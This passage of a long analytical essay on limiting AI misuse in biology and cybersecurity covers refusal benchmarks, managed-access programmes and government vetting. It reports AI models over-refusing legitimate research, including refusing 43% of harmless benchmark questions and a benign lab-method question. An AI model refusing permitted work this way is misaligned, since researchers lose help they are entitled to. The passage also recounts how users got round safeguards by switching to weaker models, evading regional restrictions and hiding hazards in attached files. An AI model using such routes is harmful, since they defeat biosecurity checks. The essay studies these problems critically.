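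In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical. The restriction reduced the help the researcher got but did not stop the research.

In the third case, someone used Opus 5 to write an entire grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the proposed work would weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Fable 5's blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, so users may still get substantial help with dual-use research when their stated purpose is benign.

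The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher compiled a collection of venom components and wrote software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifiers mostly did not interfere, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these scientists were studying new compounds.

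Anthropic wrote of the five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) also stressed the uncertainty. The company could ban the accounts without proving intent because the users had also evaded its regional restrictions. It cited that breach for the bans in both toxin cases. A regional restriction is a clearer rule to enforce than one about motives, but it blocks weapons researchers and vaccine researchers in the same country alike.

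Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's judgement either. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. That is a good reason, but without the names, people who know the laboratories cannot say whether the suspicions were fair. A banned scientist may also lose access to a tool used for much harmless work.

Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot allow beneficial research while preventing harmful research, because neither the question nor the answer reliably shows what the user intends. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the conclusion about classifiers well but give weaker support to restricting access to trusted users, because some of the scientists worked at credible institutions and might have passed a credentials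 check.

### Limiting the capability behind each request

Most of these layers leave the model's full ability in place. Rauba and colleagues would instead limit how much internal computation each request can use. They call this amount "privilege", after the computer security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs for its task.

The system has three parts. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as its apparent risk and difficulty. An allocator chooses a privilege level based on these signals, and can also consider the user's role. An enforcer restricts the model's calculations to that level while the model produces its answer. The restriction does not permanently change the weights, so the next request can run at full capability.

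The enforcer works on the weight matrices, large tables of numbers that transform information as it passes through the model. Rauba and colleagues approximate each selected matrix as a sum of r simpler pieces. At privilege level g, the model uses only the first g of them:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Each B is a column of numbers and each A is a row. If r is 100, for example, the model might use 30 pieces to correct a paragraph's grammar and all 100 for a difficult proof. Each higher level includes everything available at lower levels. A model trained only with all its pieces can behave erratically when some are missing, so at each training step the researchers also train it at a randomly chosen lower level.

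In the basic version, the allocator searches for the lowest average g that keeps the model's performance above a chosen standard. Rauba and colleagues report that they could suppress particular abilities with limited damage to others. This could be cheaper than running a separate weaker model as a fallback, and it would allow many levels between full help and very little.

However, a difficult request is not necessarily dangerous. An allocator that optimizes only for performance would give more capability to hard requests, which in biology may include the most hazardous. It also needs an estimate of risk, but the monitor, like a classifier, has trouble distinguishing a vaccine researcher from an attacker. If the monitor misclassifies the researcher's request, she gets a poor answer, and she may not know why unless the company tells her about the restriction.

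The method also gives little protection if a developer publishes the complete weights, because whoever runs the model can choose the highest privilege level. A developer could instead publish only the first few pieces of each matrix and withhold the rest. Users would have a weaker model, although further training might restore some of the missing ability.

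## How well refusals separate dangerous questions from harmless ones

With any method of withholding answers, a model may answer a question it should refuse or refuse one it should answer. A company can easily reduce one kind of mistake by making more of the other, so a useful test has to measure both.

BioTIER tests this in biology with 398 hazardous questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous questions but answered only 56.7% of the harmless ones, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). A week earlier, it had answered 37.3% of the harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered about 98% of the harmless questions but refused only about 80% of the hazardous ones.

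One way to combine the two results is Youden's J, a measure that also serves to evaluate medical tests:

J = share of hazardous questions refused − share of harmless questions refused

A model scores 1 if it refuses every hazardous question and no harmless one. A model that refuses everything or one that answers everything scores 0, because neither separates the two kinds of question. A negative score means the model refuses harmless questions more often than hazardous ones.

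| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions refused | 99% | 80% |
| Harmless questions refused | 43.3% | 2% |
| J | 0.56 | 0.78 |

By this measure, Grok 4.7 separates hazardous questions from harmless ones better than Opus 5.5 does, even though it answers about 20% of the hazardous questions and Opus 5.5 answers about 1%.

### When the stricter model is better

J gives the two shares equal weight, but people ask far more harmless questions than hazardous ones, and a missed hazard can do far more damage than a mistaken refusal. To compare the models properly, a developer needs to know how many mistakes of each kind the models make and how much harm each kind does.

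Suppose that one real request in 100,000 is hazardous, and that both models do as well on real requests as on BioTIER. Out of 100,000 requests:

- Opus 5.5 answers 0.01 hazardous requests on average and Grok 4.7 answers 0.20, so Opus 5.5 misses 0.19 fewer.
- Opus 5.5 refuses 0.433 × 99,999 ≈ 43,300 harmless requests and Grok 4.7 refuses 0.02 × 99,999 ≈ 2,000, so Opus 5.5 refuses about 41,300 more.
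- 41,300 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 217,000.

The stricter model is therefore better only if missing a hazard is more than about 217,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless question. With the previous week's results for Opus 5.5, the figure would have been about 319,000. J gives the two shares equal weight. If one request in 100,000 is hazardous, this amounts to treating a missed hazard as about 100,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal.

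Whether 217,000 is a lot depends on the harm. In the earlier invented example about when to withhold an answer, ten of about a million users were ill-intentioned, which is also one in 100,000. Answering one of them added $100,000 of expected harm, and refusing a legitimate user cost $2. The ratio of those two amounts is 50,000, so Grok 4.7's balance would be better. But with a 1% chance that a successful attack would cause $1 trillion of harm, the ratio rises to about 550,000, and Opus 5.5's balance would be better. Companies that estimate the harm differently could therefore reasonably choose different levels of strictness, even if they agree on every benchmark result.

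The calculation is only an illustration, because benchmark prompts are not a sample of real traffic. The result also depends heavily on the share of real requests that are hazardous, which is a guess. If that share is one in 1,000, the break-even figure falls to about 2,200.

BioTIER's harmless questions are also harder to classify than most of what people ask, since many were written to touch on risky subjects. Anthropic wrote in its September system card for Opus 5.5 that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" in its standard tests, which cover many subjects besides biology. This is compatible with the BioTIER result. If the two models' refusal rates on real harmless requests differed by one percentage point instead of 41, the break-even figure would be about 5,300.

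Some missed hazards are also worse than others. The hazardous set includes questions that a model should answer for verified scientists, and failing to refuse one of those probably matters less than failing to refuse one from the most dangerous set. A miss matters more when the model is more capable, because its answer is more likely to be correct and usable. A company with an unusually strong model therefore has a reason to accept more mistaken refusals.

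### Refusing more and separating better

In their original tests, Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers each BioTIER question ten times. Three smaller models voted on whether each reply contained the substance of the requested information. Replies that did were counted as answers, even if they included warnings. The share of hazardous questions refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, often because they refused few questions of any kind.

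The strictest models mistakenly refused more harmless questions. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, for a J of about 0.73. But Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the hazardous questions and answered at least 86% of the harmless ones, for a J of at least 0.81. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refuses about four percentage points more of the hazardous questions and about 30 points more of the harmless ones. Some of that extra strictness may be a reasonable response to a more capable model, but Opus 4.8's results show that a model can refuse nearly all of the hazardous questions with far fewer mistaken refusals.

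A second benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), more clearly separates how often a model refuses from how well it chooses what to refuse. It has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same protein research task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but each uses a different target. In the benign version, the target is a human protein with no known security concern. In the borderline version, it comes from a serious pathogen, and in the dual-use version, it is a toxin or comes from one of the most dangerous or tightly regulated organisms. Because the wording is otherwise nearly the same, a difference in refusals should reflect the target.

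The team tested 19 models in May 2026 and found overall refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table gives results for six of them. Its last column shows results for a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests instead of the dual-use ones.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J (dual-use) | J (plainly harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
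| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, but it refused almost everything, so its refusals are very weak evidence that a request is dangerous. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by overall refusals but had the highest J on the dual-use prompts. Ranking the models' safety by refusal rate would put these two in the wrong order.

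The same problem appears within one company, across versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt. Between that version and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts more than doubled, and the only gain was a small rise in refusals of borderline ones. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, which is fair for the prompts they used. However, they did not test whether Opus 4.7 had become harder to trick, which might have been a benefit of blocking more prompts.

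### What counts as a hazardous question

J is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. One dual-use prompt in RefusalBench asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. A scientist might want such a protein to neutralise the toxin, yet the first version of J counts a refusal as correct.

The 15 plainly harmful requests avoid this difficulty. Each asks for practical help in making something more harmful and mentions no defensive or medical purpose. The team expected any well-designed model to refuse them at least 95% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of them but only 17% of the dual-use prompts, so its J is excellent when calculated from the plainly harmful requests and poor when calculated from the dual-use prompts. Three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, refused almost none of the plainly harmful requests.

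Weidener and colleagues prefer the first version because subtle distinctions are harder to make and, in their view, matter more for biosecurity. This assumes that a model should refuse legitimate-looking research on dangerous proteins, but BioTIER's designers would want a model to help verified scientists with much of that research. On the second version, a model can score well by recognising blatant requests that a careful attacker would never make. Since both versions have weaknesses, a developer should look at both. Weidener and colleagues concede that their tests cannot establish which refusals in the borderline group were justified.

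Some replies also fall between an answer and a refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help with 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, usually leaving something out or adding caveats. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of these prompts and gave partial help with at least a tenth. A partial reply might contain most of a dangerous procedure or only general background, and counting refusals does not distinguish the two. BioTIER also gives a model the same mark for answering a hazardous question with confident nonsense as for answering it correctly, so its results measure what a model will discuss, not how much it would help an attacker.

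### Words, tasks and hidden hazards

Most questions in these two benchmarks have an obvious subject. An attacker might instead hide the dangerous part where a filter is unlikely to check. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. It contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task, which resembles work on antivenoms, asks for proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin. One fictional task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only someone who examines the attached file would discover that the protein is toxic.

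The team tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and agent software, running each task three times. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards, so their J would be negative.

The test's design makes a low score likely, because the team chose routine tasks that often contain alarming words and wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid such words. The team also does not claim that a model should accept every routine task. The negative J means that the models missed many hazards that a competent biologist would find by opening the file, but they would not necessarily do worse than chance on ordinary requests.

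Wintermute and colleagues think the safeguards mostly react to the wording of a request. They partly base this on the finding that combinations which refused routine tasks more often also refused concealed hazards more often, with a correlation of 0.91. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same pattern would appear if some companies were stricter than others about all of biology. Better evidence is that most refusals came from filters that companies run separately from the model, and these filters acted before the agent had worked through the problem. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

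The team then asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13% before. The improvement was small, and the filters blocked so many tasks that few judgements were left to count. Letting a model examine the data before anyone decides whether to refuse may be promising, but these results do not establish that it works well.

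RefusalBench provides some evidence that filters respond to more than alarming words. Anthropic's models refused 83.6% of enzyme design tasks involving harmless human proteins, but only 10.1% of tasks predicting such proteins' structures. The proteins were harmless in both cases, so the type of task seems to have made the difference. Designing a new protein is closer to making something than predicting a structure is, so a company might sensibly treat design as riskier. But refusing most enzyme design on human proteins would block a good deal of ordinary drug research.

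The company behind a model predicted refusals better than its country did. After adjusting for the task and the risk level, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with the rest (plausible range about 6 to 78). They detected no difference between American and Asian companies, but had too few models to rule one out. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited its safety policy, which suggests a standard filter more than a fresh judgement about each request. Marshall and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Google mainly refused practical questions, while Anthropic's more often refused conceptual ones too.

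The people who build these tests have interests of their own. Two biotechnology companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, led the work on BioSecBench-Refusal. Patrick Boyle, one of the study's senior authors, said in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that when using leading models for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration". SecureBio, whose mission is to prevent biological disasters, took money from several AI companies to help fund BioTIER, although it reports that funders had no influence on the questions or the analysis. Only two of BioSecBench-Refusal's 107 tasks are public. Both groups have good security reasons for keeping most of their questions private, but this means readers cannot check many of the labels.

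### Results that change within weeks

A company can adjust its filter at any time without releasing a new model. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated BioTIER on four models they had first tested in May, using the same questions and scoring.

| Model | Hazardous questions refused in May | In July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
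| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

None of the four changed by more than about two percentage points on the harmless questions. Gemini's 28-point rise probably came from a separate filter that Google had added or made stricter, since all its refusals in May came from the model and almost all in July came from a filter. Google seems to have blocked many more hazardous questions with almost no effect on the harmless ones, at least among those in BioTIER.

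In autumn, Opus 5.5 began answering about 28 more of the 144 harmless questions within a week and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones, which raised its J from about 0.36 to 0.56. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous questions in early October and about 80% a month later, and its J fell from about 0.86 to 0.78. SecureBio traced both changes to the companies' filters. It now repeats the test regularly because a developer's launch report cannot record changes made after launch.

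Results can also depend on how the tester accesses the model. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of RefusalBench's benign prompts, but in BioTIER it refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous questions and hardly any of the harmless ones. The difference in questions seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. RefusalBench's team accessed many of the models through intermediary services, some of which can apply their own filters, so one may have blocked requests that the model would have answered. Neither team has confirmed this.

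How often a model refuses also depends on the instructions it gets from whoever builds a product on it. Weidener and colleagues gave five models four sets of background instructions, one of which told the model to refuse when in doubt. The two Claude models' overall refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. The other three models' rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of the instruction to refuse when in doubt. A business using a permissive model can therefore make it much stricter, but a user who runs an open-weight model chooses the instructions.

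### When another model answers

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives a small example of a harmless question that one model refused and others answered. In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a laboratory method removes human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to find the DNA of microbes. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, and so did four open-weight models. Quick, a molecular biologist who had written the question, gave the answers marks between 60% and 85%. Opus 5 got 75%, and two of the open-weight models got 85% at their highest settings. One of those two answers cost five cents.

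This test used one question and one grader, so it does not show how the models rank or how often Opus 5.5 refuses such questions. But someone with a dangerous question may be able to switch models just as easily. In BioTIER, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, and a user who also tried five other models could get answers to 388. Only ten questions were consistently refused by all 52 models. The strictest open-weight model refused fewer than half of the 398.

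These counts overstate how easily an attacker could replace a refused answer, because DeepSeek-V3.1 is an older model and many of its answers may be poor. About 60% of the hazardous questions got an answer from at least one of the four leading models that the team tested again in July, but none of these answers came from Opus 4.8. However, in July 2026 SecureBio put the best open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a strict company may be protecting its newest capabilities for only months.

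This changes the earlier comparison between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. If nine in ten attackers refused by Opus 5.5 can get an equally good answer from another model, each refusal prevents only a tenth as much harm on average. A missed hazard would then have to count about 2.2 million times as much as a mistaken refusal for Opus 5.5, the stricter model, to be better, unless honest users could switch models just as easily.

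Marshall and colleagues propose a common minimum standard, which would help, but they warn that uniform rules could give every model the same blind spots. Models already share one such blind spot, even without common rules. Most of them freely answered questions on one dangerous theme, which also accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous questions that the four strictest models answered.

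## Restricted access for verified users

Under managed access, a company gives a restricted tool, dataset or answer only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The company can then answer a vaccine researcher's question and refuse the same question from an attacker, which a filter that checks only the question cannot do. BioTIER's middle set of questions, which models should answer only for verified scientists, depends on managed access. Someone still has to decide which subjects are dangerous.

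### Lending the tool and keeping the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the approach its name in AI. It proposed that developers let people use a model in controlled ways without giving them the model file, which they could copy and share. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how people use it, limit their requests, block users who break the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

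Developers can build some of these controls into the procedure for getting access instead of into the model. For example, a developer that doesn't want people to use its model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data. Or it could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model that way, which leaves the medical knowledge available to everyone else. With GPT-3, an early language model, OpenAI approved users individually and sorted their proposed uses into those that were generally safe, those it disallowed, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case.

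Shevlane thought that withholding selected pieces of information works badly for dual-use technology, because people end up knowing either too little to use it or enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The chatbot was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully.

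His distinction between tool and information works less well for information hazards, because a language model's answers are information. Managed access determines who first receives a detailed answer, but it has much less control over where the answer goes next, since a verified scientist can forward it to anyone.

### NTI's framework, step by step

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out a detailed plan for managed access to specialised biological models. The plan draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop, and is intended as a starting point that developers should adapt.

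A developer begins by giving its tool one of four risk levels. To choose the level, it compares the tool with a list of ways people could misuse eight kinds of biological model. It then considers whether the tool was trained on new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything known, or works across many organisms. Any of these may justify a higher level. Ideally biosecurity experts would help, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers don't have access to any.

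| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A model trained on very varied genetic or protein sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
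| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Access conditions are looser for a model on the developer's servers because the developer can supervise its use and keep its safeguards in place. Hosted access may also help more people than a download would, since running a downloaded model takes expertise and computing power that many biologists lack.

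The developer then checks the users. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. The user can show this link with an institutional email address or a reasonable explanation. If access also requires a reason for using the tool, the developer might hold a video call or check government identification, and look for publications, conference appearances or an employer with a relevant mission. If access requires a specific project, the developer checks grant documents or the institution's oversight, and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

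Companies that make DNA to order already check their customers in similar ways. For the riskiest orders, they often go further than NTI proposes and require signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. But the signature establishes only that a project exists and that the institution supports it. It reveals little about a scientist's private motives, and it offers no protection if the institution itself wants the dangerous result.

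For this reason, the developer keeps monitoring users after admitting them. The developer can count requests to spot unusual use and verify heavy users again. Software can also flag requests outside a tool's normal purpose, such as asking a general-purpose tool for a design related to a high-risk pathogen. The developer can then log the request, contact the user or refuse. A few of the people consulted suggested involving law enforcement when warranted. Carter and Butchello concede that many of these methods are underdeveloped. The developer also can't use them once someone has downloaded the model. For levels 3 and 4, the licence should therefore forbid users from sharing the model, although a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing.

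The value of verification depends on who passes. In the earlier invented example about withholding an answer, the developer refused 100,000 honest people to stop five attackers, each of whom would have added $100,000 of expected harm. Suppose 20,000 of the honest people are scientists who can pass a check, and one of the five attackers can pass it too. Verification is then worthwhile only if the answer is worth more than $5 to the average scientist ($100,000 ÷ 20,000). The average user valued it at $2, but a scientist who needs it for her work might value it far more. If only one attacker in fifty could pass, rather than one in five, the threshold would fall to 50 cents.

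### What the companies offer biologists

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit its mission. Successful applicants can use OpenAI's main models for the work described in their application, such as developing vaccines or analysing genomes. GPT-Rosalind, for frontier life-science research, has a separate application.

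The form also covers the danger from insiders. It lists channels for reporting misconduct, controls on staff access and a named person who monitors use of the programme. The organisation must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole discretion", and the terms include no appeal procedure.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted version of the company's services, available only to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

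Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for eligible organisations. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) reports that its standard access lasts a year and its high-risk access about six months. Expiry dates are a sensible precaution because people change jobs and projects change direction.

Anthropic's AI for Science programme instead offers researchers affiliated with research institutions up to $20,000 in credits over six months to use the company's models. Applications go through a biosecurity assessment, and Anthropic describes its judging decisions as "final and binding". A rejected biologist can still buy credits, but may never learn whether her application failed on scientific merit or biosecurity grounds, because Anthropic does not reply individually to unsuccessful applicants.

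### What they offer security researchers

The generally available Claude models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can get in |
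|---|---|---|
| Defense | Work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
| Red Team | The same, plus authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, with the fewest restrictions | A small group of organisations that Anthropic and the US government vet together |

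All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic's most capable family of models for cybersecurity. Independent researchers can apply as individuals, but Anthropic admits them only to the Defense tier. Applicants describe their security work and attest to the security controls their tier requires. They also need a paid plan, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, described the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters.

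Some uses stay blocked even for verified users. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which describes an earlier version of the programme, lists ransomware and mass data theft among them because they have little or no legitimate purpose. In a letter to a customer, also from before the new tiers, Anthropic (2026) explained that approved users could report a block they thought mistaken and that staff would review it. This appeal is useful, but it applies to individual blocks, not to rejected applications.

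Under Project Glasswing, the programme's predecessor, Anthropic gave access to its Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software. Claims Journal reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. By October, Anthropic had found another 5,500 through its own scanning of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners. The figures do not measure how many flaws the same teams would have found with an ordinary model, or how many they have fixed. Still, refusing everyone access would have left defenders considerably worse off.

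OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two access tiers, Blue and Red, and separate application routes for individuals, businesses and governments. According to OpenAI, individuals need to check their subscription plan, identity verification and hardware security keys (physical devices that make an account harder to steal). OpenAI also weighs the risk and the intended use, and warns that "Approval is not automatic."

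Both companies therefore have a route to access for independent security researchers, while OpenAI's biology programme has none for biologists without an employer. There is a reasonable case for the difference, since independent researchers find many software flaws, and fixing a flaw is usually quicker than defending against a pathogen.

### From award to use

A researcher who passes a company's checks may still need permission from her own institution. Lavinda, a chemist, calls the difference between receiving an award and having permission to use it the "authorization gap". On 19 September 2026 she saved the public terms of 15 programmes that give academics access to AI. Ten met her criteria, and AI companies ran six of the ten. She then coded the terms in two separate AI-assisted passes for features such as eligibility, duration and liability.

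Lavinda found only three hidden requirements for institutional approval on each pass, after expecting many. The terms of nine programmes set out who could apply, but six programmes did not specify how long access would last, and seven did not report whether recipients used it or what they achieved.

The terms of eight or nine of the ten programmes, depending on the pass, did not establish that a researcher could start her intended work without further action by her institution. Nearly all of these were possible or unclear cases. Only one was definite, and only in one pass. The two passes gave the same classification for only five programmes.

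Lavinda also followed her own award, a 25-seat workspace that she wanted to share with supervised students. Her university required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked for permission to use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information and received an automated ticket. Eighteen days later she had received no substantive reply, and the university still had not answered when she published.

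One case, in which the author was the applicant, shows that this can happen but not how often. Eighteen days is also a short time in university administration, and most of the ten programmes offer credits or free use, not access to restricted answers. Even so, a university with no procedure for approving a free subscription is unlikely to have one for approving a model that discusses virology.

Lavinda recommends that companies report how many recipients start using their access and how long that takes. Companies tend to publicise the number of places they offer. For example, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted seats, a figure that would include any seat still waiting for a university's approval.

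### Who is left out

Checks that rely on institutions favour people who belong to them. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. Some of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not an automated check, to judge each application. Another interviewee stressed the importance of free or low-cost access, but Anthropic's cybersecurity programme requires a paid plan.

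A small laboratory may also struggle with the paperwork. OpenAI's form suits a university with a compliance office better than a team of four, where the same person may use the model and monitor for insider threats. A laboratory in a poorer country may have no institutional website or recent publications to show, even if it is closest to an outbreak. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, which excludes laboratories there.

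The biology programmes are poorly suited to journalists. OpenAI's list of approved uses doesn't include reporting, though it does include "life-sciences diligence", which usually means assessing a company before investing in or buying it. The list isn't exhaustive, but a newspaper would still have to show that biology research was consistent with its mission. A reporter checking whether a company had exaggerated a biological danger might also find that only the company's approved customers could test the claim.

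Some legitimate users may choose not to apply. One of NTI's interviewees pointed out that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Interviewees also worried that people abroad might find it difficult to participate in a platform run by the US government.

Funders could vouch for laboratories whose work they know, including new or obscure ones. Carter and Butchello suggest that platforms could rely on existing communities, such as scientists who share a funder, to establish which users are legitimate. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to a platform for equitable access to its biological AI tools. Newcomers whom nobody knows would still have trouble getting access.

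### Government as the verifier

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. Wide availability may also benefit the powerful most. Handcuffs, for example, mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access.

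The US government has begun helping to vet Anthropic's Specialized tier and has sought to examine models before their public release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

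Events that summer support the argument. Export controls are meant to restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, but the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market entirely from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen a rival lose its best models for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary review.

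One forced withdrawal and one request are only two cases, and a true licensing system would require permission for every release. But informal control can be worse than a licence for companies and their users, because a licence applicant can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether its demands were proportionate to the danger.

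A government has advantages as a verifier. It may know about hostile groups unknown to a company, and it has a legitimate interest in who tests attacks on a power grid. But it can also favour its own citizens and allies, or punish a company it dislikes. Its decisions can override a company's own checks, as they did in June for the approved users of Mythos 5.

Anthropic has since restricted access voluntarily. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June it had released Fable 5 without waiting for better filters, a decision that mostly burdened biologists. The pause instead affects every customer and delays Anthropic's own sales.

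The pause applies to general release, and Anthropic has promised members of its cybersecurity programme access to "new models moving forward". If it keeps that promise during the pause, verified users could have its newest models while everyone else waits, and a rejected application would put a security researcher at a greater disadvantage than it did in October.

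## Editors, academics and journalists as gatekeepers

Journal editors, academics and journalists have been deciding what people may learn for much longer than AI companies have. Any one of them can usually stop very little, though, because a rejected author can publish elsewhere.

### Journal editors after 2001

Journal editors usually judge whether a paper is sound and important enough to publish, with help from referees, who are other scientists in the same field. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and newsrooms in 2001, killing five people, editors also had to consider whether a sound paper might help with an attack.

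In January 2003 a group of editors, scientists and US officials met in Washington to discuss scientific publication and security. The Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) carries 32 names, including the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Nearly all of the group agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, although "we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". The group said that an editor who concludes that a paper would do more harm than good should have it modified or not publish it. It also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. In a dangerous subject, an attacker may need those same details, and the group left editors to resolve the conflict case by case.

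The editors were partly trying to prevent government intervention. Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that officials had encouraged scientists to draw up their own scheme. Eckard Wimmer, a microbiologist who signed the statement, recalled a warning that the government might otherwise "put the screws on".

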